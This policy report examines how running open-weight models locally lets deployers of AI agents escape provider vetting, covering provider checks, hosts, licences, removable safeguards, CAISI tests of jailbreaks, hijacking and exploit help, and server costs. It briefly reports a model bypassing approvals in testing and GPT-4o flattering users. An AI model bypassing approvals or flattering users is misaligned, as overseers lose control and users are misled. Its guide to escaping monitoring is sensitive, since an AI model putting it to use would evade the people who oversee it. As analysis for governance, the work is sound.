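# Open-weight models as a route around AI provider vetting of agents

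## What do AI providers check before they let an agent run?

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Some developers publish this file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such a model is called open-weight, whether or not the developer also releases the code and training data. Other developers keep the file private, and outsiders can use these closed models only through a service that the developer controls or licenses. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) makes the same distinction. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model locally, while users of a closed model have to go through the vendor's network.

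A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, usually through an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can refuse a customer, set conditions, monitor requests and cut off access. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't deal with a provider. How much vetting they avoid depends on what providers check, which is less than one might expect.

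### Agents with and without limits

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment account. The model proposes a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This loop repeats until the agent reaches a goal, without a person directing each step. The deployer is the person or organisation that builds the agent and runs it.

An unbounded agent has no effective limit on its goal, running time, spending, tools or reach, and no set point at which it stops. For comparison, a firm might use a bounded agent to restock its supplies. Its payment card declines anything beyond $2,000 a week, and a manager must approve any order above $200 before it goes out. The agent can only read the stock list, search the catalogues of approved suppliers and fill in an order form, and each run ends after an hour, finished or not. An unbounded version would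 also aim to keep the shelves full at low prices, but its card has no cap, it has a web browser and a command line, each run starts the next one, and nobody approves anything. It might do the job well for months. It might also commit the firm to a five-year supply contract, even if nobody involved meant any harm, because nothing in the set-up would prevent it.

The word "effective" matters in that definition. A card that declines a charge limits spending whatever the model outputs. An instruction to stay under $2,000 works only as long as the model complies, and models do not always comply. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in its release announcement *Made with Fable 5.1* that its new model could still sometimes bypass approvals in testing.

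### The four powers of a provider

Provider vetting covers all the checks a provider makes on deployers, and it has four parts. Admission is deciding who gets an account or access to a particular model. Conditions of use are the rules a deployer accepts in return, such as a ban on spam or a duty to have a person review certain decisions. Monitoring is checking the traffic for breaches, mostly with software. Removal is suspending or closing an account, or withdrawing a capability from everyone.

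For the restocking agent, a provider might ask who the firm is, require a human to approve large orders, scan the requests for signs of fraud, and cut the firm off if it finds any. These powers depend on one another. Dishonest deployers can ignore the rules if nobody monitors compliance, and a deployer that has been removed can sign up again if the provider doesn't vet new customers carefully.

### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications

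OpenAI began by using all four. In June 2020 it opened an API to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a customer sent it, and at first admitted only customers it had approved. Each application then had to pass a production review before going live. In its announcement of the API, as updated that September, OpenAI listed the questions its reviewers asked: whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the applicant planned to address misuse, and who the end users would be.

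Open-endedness was a key factor because OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Applicants could reduce the risk by keeping a human in the loop, filtering the output, restricting the topics or capping the length of inputs and outputs. In a later post, OpenAI said it required developers to put in place safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or human review before they moved into production.

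These rules were strict about chatbots. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked about building an open-ended conversational AI and was told no, because people might grow attached to it, misuse it or turn to it for medical and legal advice. Another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, gives the official rationale, which was to limit chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose". In the same thread, a developer complained that their product had become impermissible halfway through its development.

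Applicants had to show fairly little. According to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, the form asked for contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration, and answers about the use case and plans for growth. In the thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, one applicant asked how much technical architecture to describe and was told that a high-level summary should be fine. A developer posting as s1 learned that an application needed review even if no user ever saw GPT-3's output directly, and that an answer usually came within one or two business days. The reviewers judged the description and demonstration without inspecting the running system.

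### Why keep the model behind an interface?

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would pay for research, and the model was too large for most customers to run themselves. OpenAI could also adjust access if harmful applications turned up, which it could not do with a published model.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turns that last reason into a general argument, with GPT-3 as the main example. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them what they would need to rebuild or alter it. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how. They can be built into the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests, or they can be procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text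 from the training data, or could instead vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, because a user who has the parameters can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Shevlane argues that a developer can't share know-how selectively, the way a hospital can disclose some facts about a patient and withhold others. No amount of disclosure limits users to beneficial uses, because they know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The release was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Published information also cannot be taken back, and the first recipients can pass it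 on. Giving users access through an interface avoids both problems. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which can screen each order without handing over the printer.

One objection is that this concentrates power in a few companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane accepts the concern and gives two answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, as the law does for shops that sell alcohol. The second is that free distribution lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. The second answer seems weaker for a customer whom a provider has refused, because that customer wanted the freedom to use the technology, which an open-weight model supplies.

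### From reviewing applications to verifying customers

OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch in 2022. It had dropped the waiting list for its platform in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, but still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). Tens of thousands of developers were using the platform by then. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from 25 October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for approval if they submitted a registration form, kept to the rules and passed on an identifier for each end user. On 9 November the company abolished registration too. Its explanation, which a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, was that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively, with less friction for developers at the start.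 There is some sense in this, since monitoring can show what an application does and not just what its developer intends. But it also meant that the first check now came after launch. Later that month OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot similar to those it had forbidden its customers to build.

The remaining rules place few limits on agents. Under the usage policies in force since 20 November 2026, customers may not automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, employment, medicine and critical infrastructure. A company needs prior approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build a model into its own application. Anyone using the models for national security or law enforcement also needs prior approval. The policies do not limit how long an agent runs, how much it spends or which tools it has, although OpenAI's *Terms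 & policies* index lists separate policies for particular products such as its Operator agent. The restocking agent probably falls outside the high-stakes list, in which case its deployer could launch either version without asking anyone.

Admission checks later returned for certain people and capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or driving licence. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company's reasoning that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds users' documents and selfies, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

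The same month, Anthropic restricted access to a new model much more tightly. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn separate weaknesses into a complete attack. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements before joining (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company seems not to have expected restricting access to contain these abilities for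 long. Willison (2026) quotes its April warning that they would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and in May Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months.

Anthropic then sold the same abilities more broadly by offering one underlying model under two names, as described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available to everyone. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screened its traffic, and when they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it could look for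 attacks spread over many requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version, describes the same division between Fable and Mythos.

To get past the classifiers, a customer now applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | No default limit |
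| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, development of exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An in-house team that applies for the middle tier must document its employer's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

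OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. CyberScoop reported that it launched with three levels of model, with stronger identity checks for the most permissive. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. An individual who wants Blue must verify their identity and register a physical security key. Red is open only to organisations. OpenAI states in its Daybreak guide that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval, and that customers may use Daybreak only for internal work.

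Most of this scrutiny falls on the customer, whereas the GPT-3 review concentrated on the application. Anthropic still considers how open-ended an application is in one part of its programme, which covers security firms that want to build products on the less restricted models. A firm can apply if its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. If customers can prompt the model themselves, Anthropic calls the product unconstrained and does not yet accept applications.

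Governments have also begun to influence who gets access, as Shevlane had suggested they might, though less systematically. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), and a US directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for some weeks. OpenAI's own statement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, confirms that it started with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. In July CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, in a story reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and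 that the companies alone decided on timing and scope. The companies' later pages describe something between these two accounts. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest cyber tier together with the US government, and it at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States while it discussed wider access with officials. This gives the government a real role in the most sensitive tiers but falls well short of official approval of every deployer.

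### What a provider can verify

Throughout these changes, providers have seen only the prompts that enter their models from customers' systems and the outputs that go back. For a GPT-3 application, that could be most of the system. Shevlane describes a chatbot for mathematics questions that was little more than a template, which placed the user's question after a few sample exchanges, one of them a polite refusal to discuss politics. A provider reading those prompts could "in theory" notice if the developer made the chatbot more open-ended than promised.

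With an agent, the provider sees more in one respect, because the results of the agent's actions go back to the model as new input. Someone who read the restocking agent's traffic would find descriptions of its tools, the prices it compared and the orders it placed, but they could not tell whether its declared limits exist. If the agent spends $1,400 in a week, the card may have a cap of $2,000 or no cap at all. A tool described as a request for the manager's approval may reach a manager or a script that always answers yes. Nine days of steady requests could be a single job without an end or two hundred short ones. The provider observes the agent's behaviour, which reveals a limit only when the agent runs into it.

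A provider can enforce limits on its own side of the interface, such as by rationing requests. Anthropic's cyber programme automatically checks how long access keys remain valid and how many people hold seats, and switches access off when a customer exceeds the limit. For controls on the customer's side, such as background checks on staff or restrictions on outgoing network connections, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has them. An attestation has some value, since a false one presumably gives the provider grounds to remove the organisation, but the provider is still relying on the organisation's word.

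Human approval is the hardest limit to assess from outside. Happe and colleagues point out that it helps a well-meaning operator catch accidents but doesn't stop a malicious one, who can approve the harmful step. Even if a provider could confirm that a manager was behind every order, it would still have to trust the manager.

Customers' privacy demands further limit what providers can see. Many businesses do not want a supplier to store their prompts, so Anthropic is phasing in a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring still runs, but the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. If the monitoring flags an agent, staff at the organisation that deployed it do any human review by default.

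## Which controls disappear when a deployer runs the model itself?

How much vetting remains depends on who runs the model. Developers who publish a model's weights often sell access to it too. Z.ai and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies with open-weight models, each run an API, and a deployer who uses one has a provider to deal with, as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic does. The deployer could instead buy access from a third-party host, a company that runs another developer's model and sells access to it. Or it could self-host, running the model on hardware it owns or rents, with no model provider in between.

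| Power | Developer's own API | Third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The developer decides who gets an account and which models it opens | The host decides, but a deployer it refuses can try another host | Nobody decides, though a deployer who rents hardware needs an account with a cloud company |
| Conditions of use | The developer's usage policies | The host's terms and the developer's licence | The developer's licence |
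| Monitoring | The developer can scan the traffic | The host can scan the traffic, but may not | Only the deployer sees the traffic |
| Removal | The developer can close the account or withdraw the model from everyone | The host can close the account or drop the model, but only for its own customers | Nobody outside can switch the model off |

Even for their own services, developers set different rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of use of five developers. All five prohibit uses that endanger children, and four set special requirements for high-risk uses, but the prohibitions at DeepSeek, Google and xAI are much more minimal than Anthropic's. A deployer who dislikes Anthropic's conditions can therefore find looser written terms without downloading a model, though the terms don't show how closely each company monitors its customers.

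### Third-party hosts as a middle case

Much open-weight use happens on somebody else's service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that businesses running these models in production often get them through a hosted API. The best public figures come from gateways, which give a customer one account and pass its requests on to many models and hosts. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic of more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) on one gateway, OpenRouter. Open-weight models had reached about a third of that traffic by late 2025. On a gateway run by the web company Vercel, they processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). By November, OpenRouter was handling 210 trillion tokens a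 week, and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) attributes 111 trillion of them to leading Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

Gateway figures exclude self-hosted models because a gateway counts only the requests that pass through it. The number of agents running without any provider is unknown. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and relies mainly on three hosting companies, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, as indicators. Download counts don't reliably measure use either, since people download models that they never run.

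A host has the same technical ability as OpenAI to check identities, scan traffic and close accounts. It is harder to establish how much hosts use these controls than to find their written terms. NVIDIA, for example, offers GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai lets anyone use freely, under NVIDIA's own trial service terms. Databricks, a data company that hosts many models, lists the developers' licences and use policies and makes each customer responsible for complying with them. For the Kimi models of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Databricks also forbids customers to train a competing system on the output or to remove legal notices. Those two rules protect a business, not the people an agent might harm. Making customers responsible is an easy way to pass on a rule, but it doesn't mean that anyone checks compliance.

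OpenRouter does look at some content, but to sort it by topic. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, a classifier labels about 0.25% of prompts and responses with topics such as programming or role-play. Users opt in for a discount, and OpenRouter keeps only totals that it can't trace back to a customer. This protects privacy, but it also means the data can't help catch a fraudster. Anthropic, by contrast, stores traffic and searches it for attacks. The hosts behind OpenRouter's gateway may still run their own checks for misuse.

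Banning a customer is probably the weakest power a host has. A customer banned by Anthropic loses Claude, but one banned by a host can often buy access to the same model elsewhere. OpenRouter worked with more than 60 providers in 2025. Li and colleagues found that hosts of the same model differ in speed, in how much text they accept at once and in how they report errors, so an agent tuned to one host may need some repair on the next. But a few days of repair is a minor setback, so a strict host mostly protects itself unless the others are strict too.

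A cloud company can host a model for its customers or rent them hardware to run their own. Amazon does both, offering hosted models through its Bedrock service. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers what a cloud company could monitor in each case. If it hosts the model, it could scan content automatically and keep logs only when a precise filter finds signs of misuse. If the customer runs the model on rented hardware, monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing, a technology that protects data even while a machine is processing it. The company could also look for unusual patterns of computation, but misuse might not stand out from ordinary heavy use. For now, a company renting out hardware knows who is paying and roughly how hard the machines are working, but little about what the agent is doing.

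### Limits and checks on limits

A self-hosted agent can still have limits. If the firm with the restocking agent moves it from Anthropic's API to an open-weight model on rented machines, the card's cap, the manager's approval, the short list of tools and the one-hour stop all remain, because the provider never supplied them.

In some respects the firm has more control than before. It can record every prompt and answer, and it can turn the machine off. If it buys its own hardware, it can also keep sensitive data off other companies' servers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare, lists this as a benefit of open weights. Many lawful deployers presumably self-host to protect their data, and would do so even if no provider had ever refused anyone.

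A deployer that runs the model itself removes the outsider who could verify or enforce a limit. Suppose an employee deletes the agent's one-hour stop because it is inconvenient. With a provider, the agent's requests would continue through the night and the weekend, but the provider would at least have a chance to notice and slow them down. On the firm's own machines, the agent runs until somebody at the firm checks on it. If the employee also gives it a command line and a payment card with no spending limit, the firm has an unbounded agent that nobody outside has any way of knowing about.

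How much control is lost depends on the limit. Self-hosting changes rather little for spending on supplies, because a provider never knew whether the agent's payment card had a cap. It changes more for running time and volume, because a provider can count requests and refuse further ones. A prepaid balance with a provider also runs out eventually and stops the agent, whatever its instructions, whereas on hardware the firm already owns, another hour costs little more than the electricity.

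Technical mechanisms may not restore the outside check if the deployer is hostile. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules while a model is in use, and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. However, the ratings come from evidence about large commercial providers, and they hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A hostile deployer can lie about which model it is running, or subvert attestation, the technical means by which a machine proves what software is on it. Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and treats self-hosted open-weight models as a case where mechanisms that depend on a platform become less effective. An honest firm can still invite an auditor to inspect its caps and logs, but the firms that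 most need an audit are the least likely to ask for one.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights?

If a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, that training is in the weights, so the refusals come with the download. Filters, classifiers, logs and bans are separate programs and procedures that stay with the provider. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so the difference between them gives an idea of how much can lie outside the weights. A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, and a conscientious deployer may well use it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes switching it off as trivial for anyone who has the model.

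The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested what safeguards remain without the provider's controls. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the model shortly after its release in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and added no filters, so that the set-up matched what a self-hosting deployer would have.

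Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with cyberattacks depended heavily on how the request looked. CAISI first gave the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then ran the model as an agent on ten tasks in exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a usable attack. In each task, the model received a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that repairs the flaw, and was told to build the most powerful attack it could. It did not refuse any of the ten tasks.

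For agents, the second result seems more important. An agent usually receives its work as a series of technical steps, few of which reveal a criminal purpose. Defenders develop exploits too, and Anthropic allows security teams it has vetted to do this kind of work, so it would be a little unfair to blame the result on careless training. A trained refusal can be based only on the text of the request, while a provider can ask who is making the request, check the answer and review the customer's other activity. Without a provider, the model has to treat security professionals and criminals alike, and GLM-5.2 helped with all ten tasks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, behaved similarly in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

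In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models that CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models did. CAISI scored compliance and level of detail but didn't check whether the answers were correct. It tested the US models with their providers' filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 with none. Some of the difference may come from weaker refusal training at Z.ai and some from the missing filters, and the test can't separate the two. The combined difference is what matters to a deployer choosing between a closed model's API and a self-hosted model, but it is a poor basis for ranking developers by how well they train refusals.

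The model did better on agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, to make it carry out the attacker's task. CAISI set up a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried the best of 31 publicly available attacks on each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks against a single task. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This resistance also comes with the weights, and the restocking firm has good reason to keep it, because it does not want a supplier's email to be able to redirect its orders.

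Refusals mainly protect other people, so a deployer with bad intentions has a reason to remove them. Anyone who holds the weights can do so, and CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist such tampering. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and worry more about the highly motivated few. The refusals that CAISI measured therefore offer some protection against a casual or careless deployer. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own API or any third-party service, and warns that results there could differ, particularly on safeguards, because a host can add its own filters.

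### What can a licence control?

When a deployer hosts the model itself, the developer can set conditions of use only through the licence. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model, provided that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Running an unbounded agent on GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't breach the licence, though it may break the law.

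Moonshot AI's own licence for Kimi K3 gives it some influence over companies that host the model for others, but no comparable influence over deployers that host it themselves. The licence's only limit on what users do with the model is that they must obey the law. Its other conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 commercially if its group earned more than $20 million over twelve months, and very large products must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements. The technology blog Interconnected remarks that almost every cloud platform exceeds the $20 million threshold, while anybody with enough hardware can download the 1.56 terabytes and run the model without contacting Moonshot. Moonshot could use its agreements with hosts to insist that they vet their customers, although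 the licence doesn't commit it to do so.

Meta went further with its Llama models. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* binds users to an acceptable use policy, and the later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits a long list of activities, including violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children. According to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. This gives Meta a contractual power of removal, but Meta relies on the user who broke the rules to delete the file.

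Meta can't terminate a license until it learns of a breach, and a developer doesn't automatically receive information about how its model is used on someone else's machine. Meta might find out from a public product, a leak, a court case or a complaint, and it does ask people to report violations. An agent used quietly inside a company, or by a gang, is unlikely to produce any of these. Even when harm is discovered, someone has to work out which model was involved and who ran it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to trace their use or decide who is accountable.

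A use-restricted licence gives the licensor grounds to sue and probably influences companies that have lawyers and a reputation to lose, but those companies would be the easiest deployers to deal with under any system. Meta has released at least one newer model on easier terms. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model intended for agents that run locally, under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with no acceptable use policy (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)).

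### Why release cannot be undone

A provider that hosts its model can correct a mistake for all its customers at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged everyone to switch, but the old copies would have kept working.

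Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. A determined person may still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The model's developer also can't ensure that people install an improved version, so a business that built its agent on a flawed model keeps the flaw until it decides to update.

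Government orders are also less effective when deployers run the model themselves. The US directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could cut off customers' access to both models because Anthropic controlled them. A similar order against GLM-5.2 could stop American hosts from offering it, which would affect many deployers because much open-weight use is hosted. But deployers who had saved the weights could keep running the model, legally or not.

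This makes the period before release the most important. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer first offers limited access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. Kimi K3's release roughly followed this pattern, though Moonshot may not have intended it as a precaution. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI released their findings on 23 July, which left Moonshot at most four days to act on them while it still controlled every copy.

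## What does it take to run a capable open-weight agent?

Anyone can download GLM-5.2 for free, but most computers can't run it because it doesn't fit in their memory. Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and the weights normally have to fit in the GPUs' own fast memory. A deployer can estimate the memory a model needs by multiplying its parameter count by the bytes per parameter, then adding room for the text the agent is working on.

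### How much memory does a model need?

The bytes per parameter depend on precision, which is how finely the file records each number. A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Coarser rounding reduces quality only slightly. According to SGLang's *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, a mostly 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 scores within about one point of the 8-bit version on three benchmarks.

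GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, so its weights need about 744 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough to hold the weights with about 384 GB left over. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need about 1.5 TB, more than the server has.

Much of the spare memory goes to context, the text that the model takes into account at each step. The server stores intermediate results for every token of an agent's history so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at each step. GLM-5.2 can handle a million tokens of context, but the 8-bit version is limited to about 500,000 on eight H200s, according to Phala's model page *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*. Phala's 4-bit version shrinks the weights enough for the full million to fit. Context length matters more for agents than for chatbots because an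 agent adds the result of every action to its history.

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. About 39 billion of its parameters are active at a time, according to *GLM-5.2*, a guide from vLLM, another free program of this kind. The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token takes, and so how fast the model runs. But all the experts must stay loaded in memory because different tokens may use different ones, as the chip maker AMD (2026) explains in its instructions for running Kimi K3. This design suits a host whose thousands of customers share the cost of the memory better than a deployer who has to pay for all of it to run one agent.

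Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which Moonshot publishes at 4-bit precision. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 TB, but the file is 1.56 TB because some parts have higher precision. That is more than the memory of eight H200s. AMD ran the model on eight of its MI355X chips, which have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, and calculated that a single million-token history would add about 15 GB on each chip.

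At the other end of the range, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. It needs 27 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, or about 14 GB at 4 bits. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has 32 GB, so the 8-bit version just fits and the 4-bit version leaves room for a longer history.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Hardware that holds it | Cost of running it for a month |
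|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 8 B300 or 8 MI355X | About $82,000 in rent (8 B300) |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 744 GB at 8-bit | 8 H200 | About $22,000 to $40,000 in rent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB at 4-bit | 1 RTX 5090 | About $63 in electricity, once the deployer owns the card |

### What does a server cost?

The rents in the table come from two price lists. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives rates for reserved servers up to October 2026. Eight H200s cost $47.76 to $54.92 an hour, depending on the version and region, and eight of the newer B300s cost $112.32. Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)*, found on-demand rates of $3.85 to $5.40 an hour per H200 at smaller, specialised cloud companies, or about $31 to $43 for eight. The largest cloud companies charged about twice as much on demand. An agent that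 runs GLM-5.2 continuously on its own server therefore costs at least $22,000 for a month of about 730 hours, even if it spends most of that time waiting for web pages to load.

Sharing the server greatly reduces the cost per agent. SGLang estimates that one eight-GPU server can handle 60 to 90 requests at once if each involves about 9,000 tokens. If that many agents share a server that rents for $35,000 a month, each costs between $390 and $580 a month. Agents with long histories take up more memory, so fewer would fit.

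A deployer can also buy the server. Peterson puts the price at around $300,000 for eight H200s, which is less than nine months' rent at Amazon's lowest rate. After that, the main running cost is electricity. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists a total power draw of 1.37 kW per chip, so at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour the eight-chip server uses about $1.64 of electricity an hour.

Even an operator who can afford a server may not find one to rent. In spring 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the price of a one-year contract for the older H100 had risen almost 40% in about six months. Prices have since been steadier. Peterson found that average H200 rates rose only about 2% between early August and early November.

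### When is self-hosting cheaper than paying per token?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cost of running agents on simulated cyberattacks. A run of 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed, cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' list prices for API access, not the cost of self-hosting. AISI warns that real computing costs may differ because it didn't use the developers' own services for the open-weight models.

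At Amazon's lowest rate, eight H200s cost about $1,146 a day. The same money would buy 25 runs of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices, or 13 on Opus. A deployer who rents a server must therefore process about 2.5 billion tokens a day before self-hosting GLM-5.2 becomes cheaper than buying it from Z.ai.

It isn't clear that the server could do that much work. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, measured about 7,270 tokens a second on eight B200s, a faster chip than the H200, with 32 requests running in parallel. That is about 630 million tokens a day, or six runs. But Lambda used random text, while an agent's requests mostly repeat its earlier history, which the server can reuse with little extra computation. The capacity for agents is probably several times higher, but the server would still have to run many agents day and night. A single agent wouldn't come close, since Phala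 reports a top speed of about 118 tokens a second for one stream of output on eight H200s, or about ten million output tokens a day.

The threshold is lower for someone who owns the hardware. Spreading the $300,000 over three years and adding electricity comes to about $313 a day, the price of seven GLM-5.2 runs. That excludes staff, repairs and the building.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long purchased hardware takes to pay for itself. It does so once the price of the GPUs plus the electricity used so far is less than a closed model's API would have charged for the same number of tokens. A single RTX 5090 running small models, then priced at about $2,000, paid for itself within about three months. Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, needed $240,000 of hardware, which took between 9 and 69 months to pay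 for itself, depending on which closed model K2 replaced.

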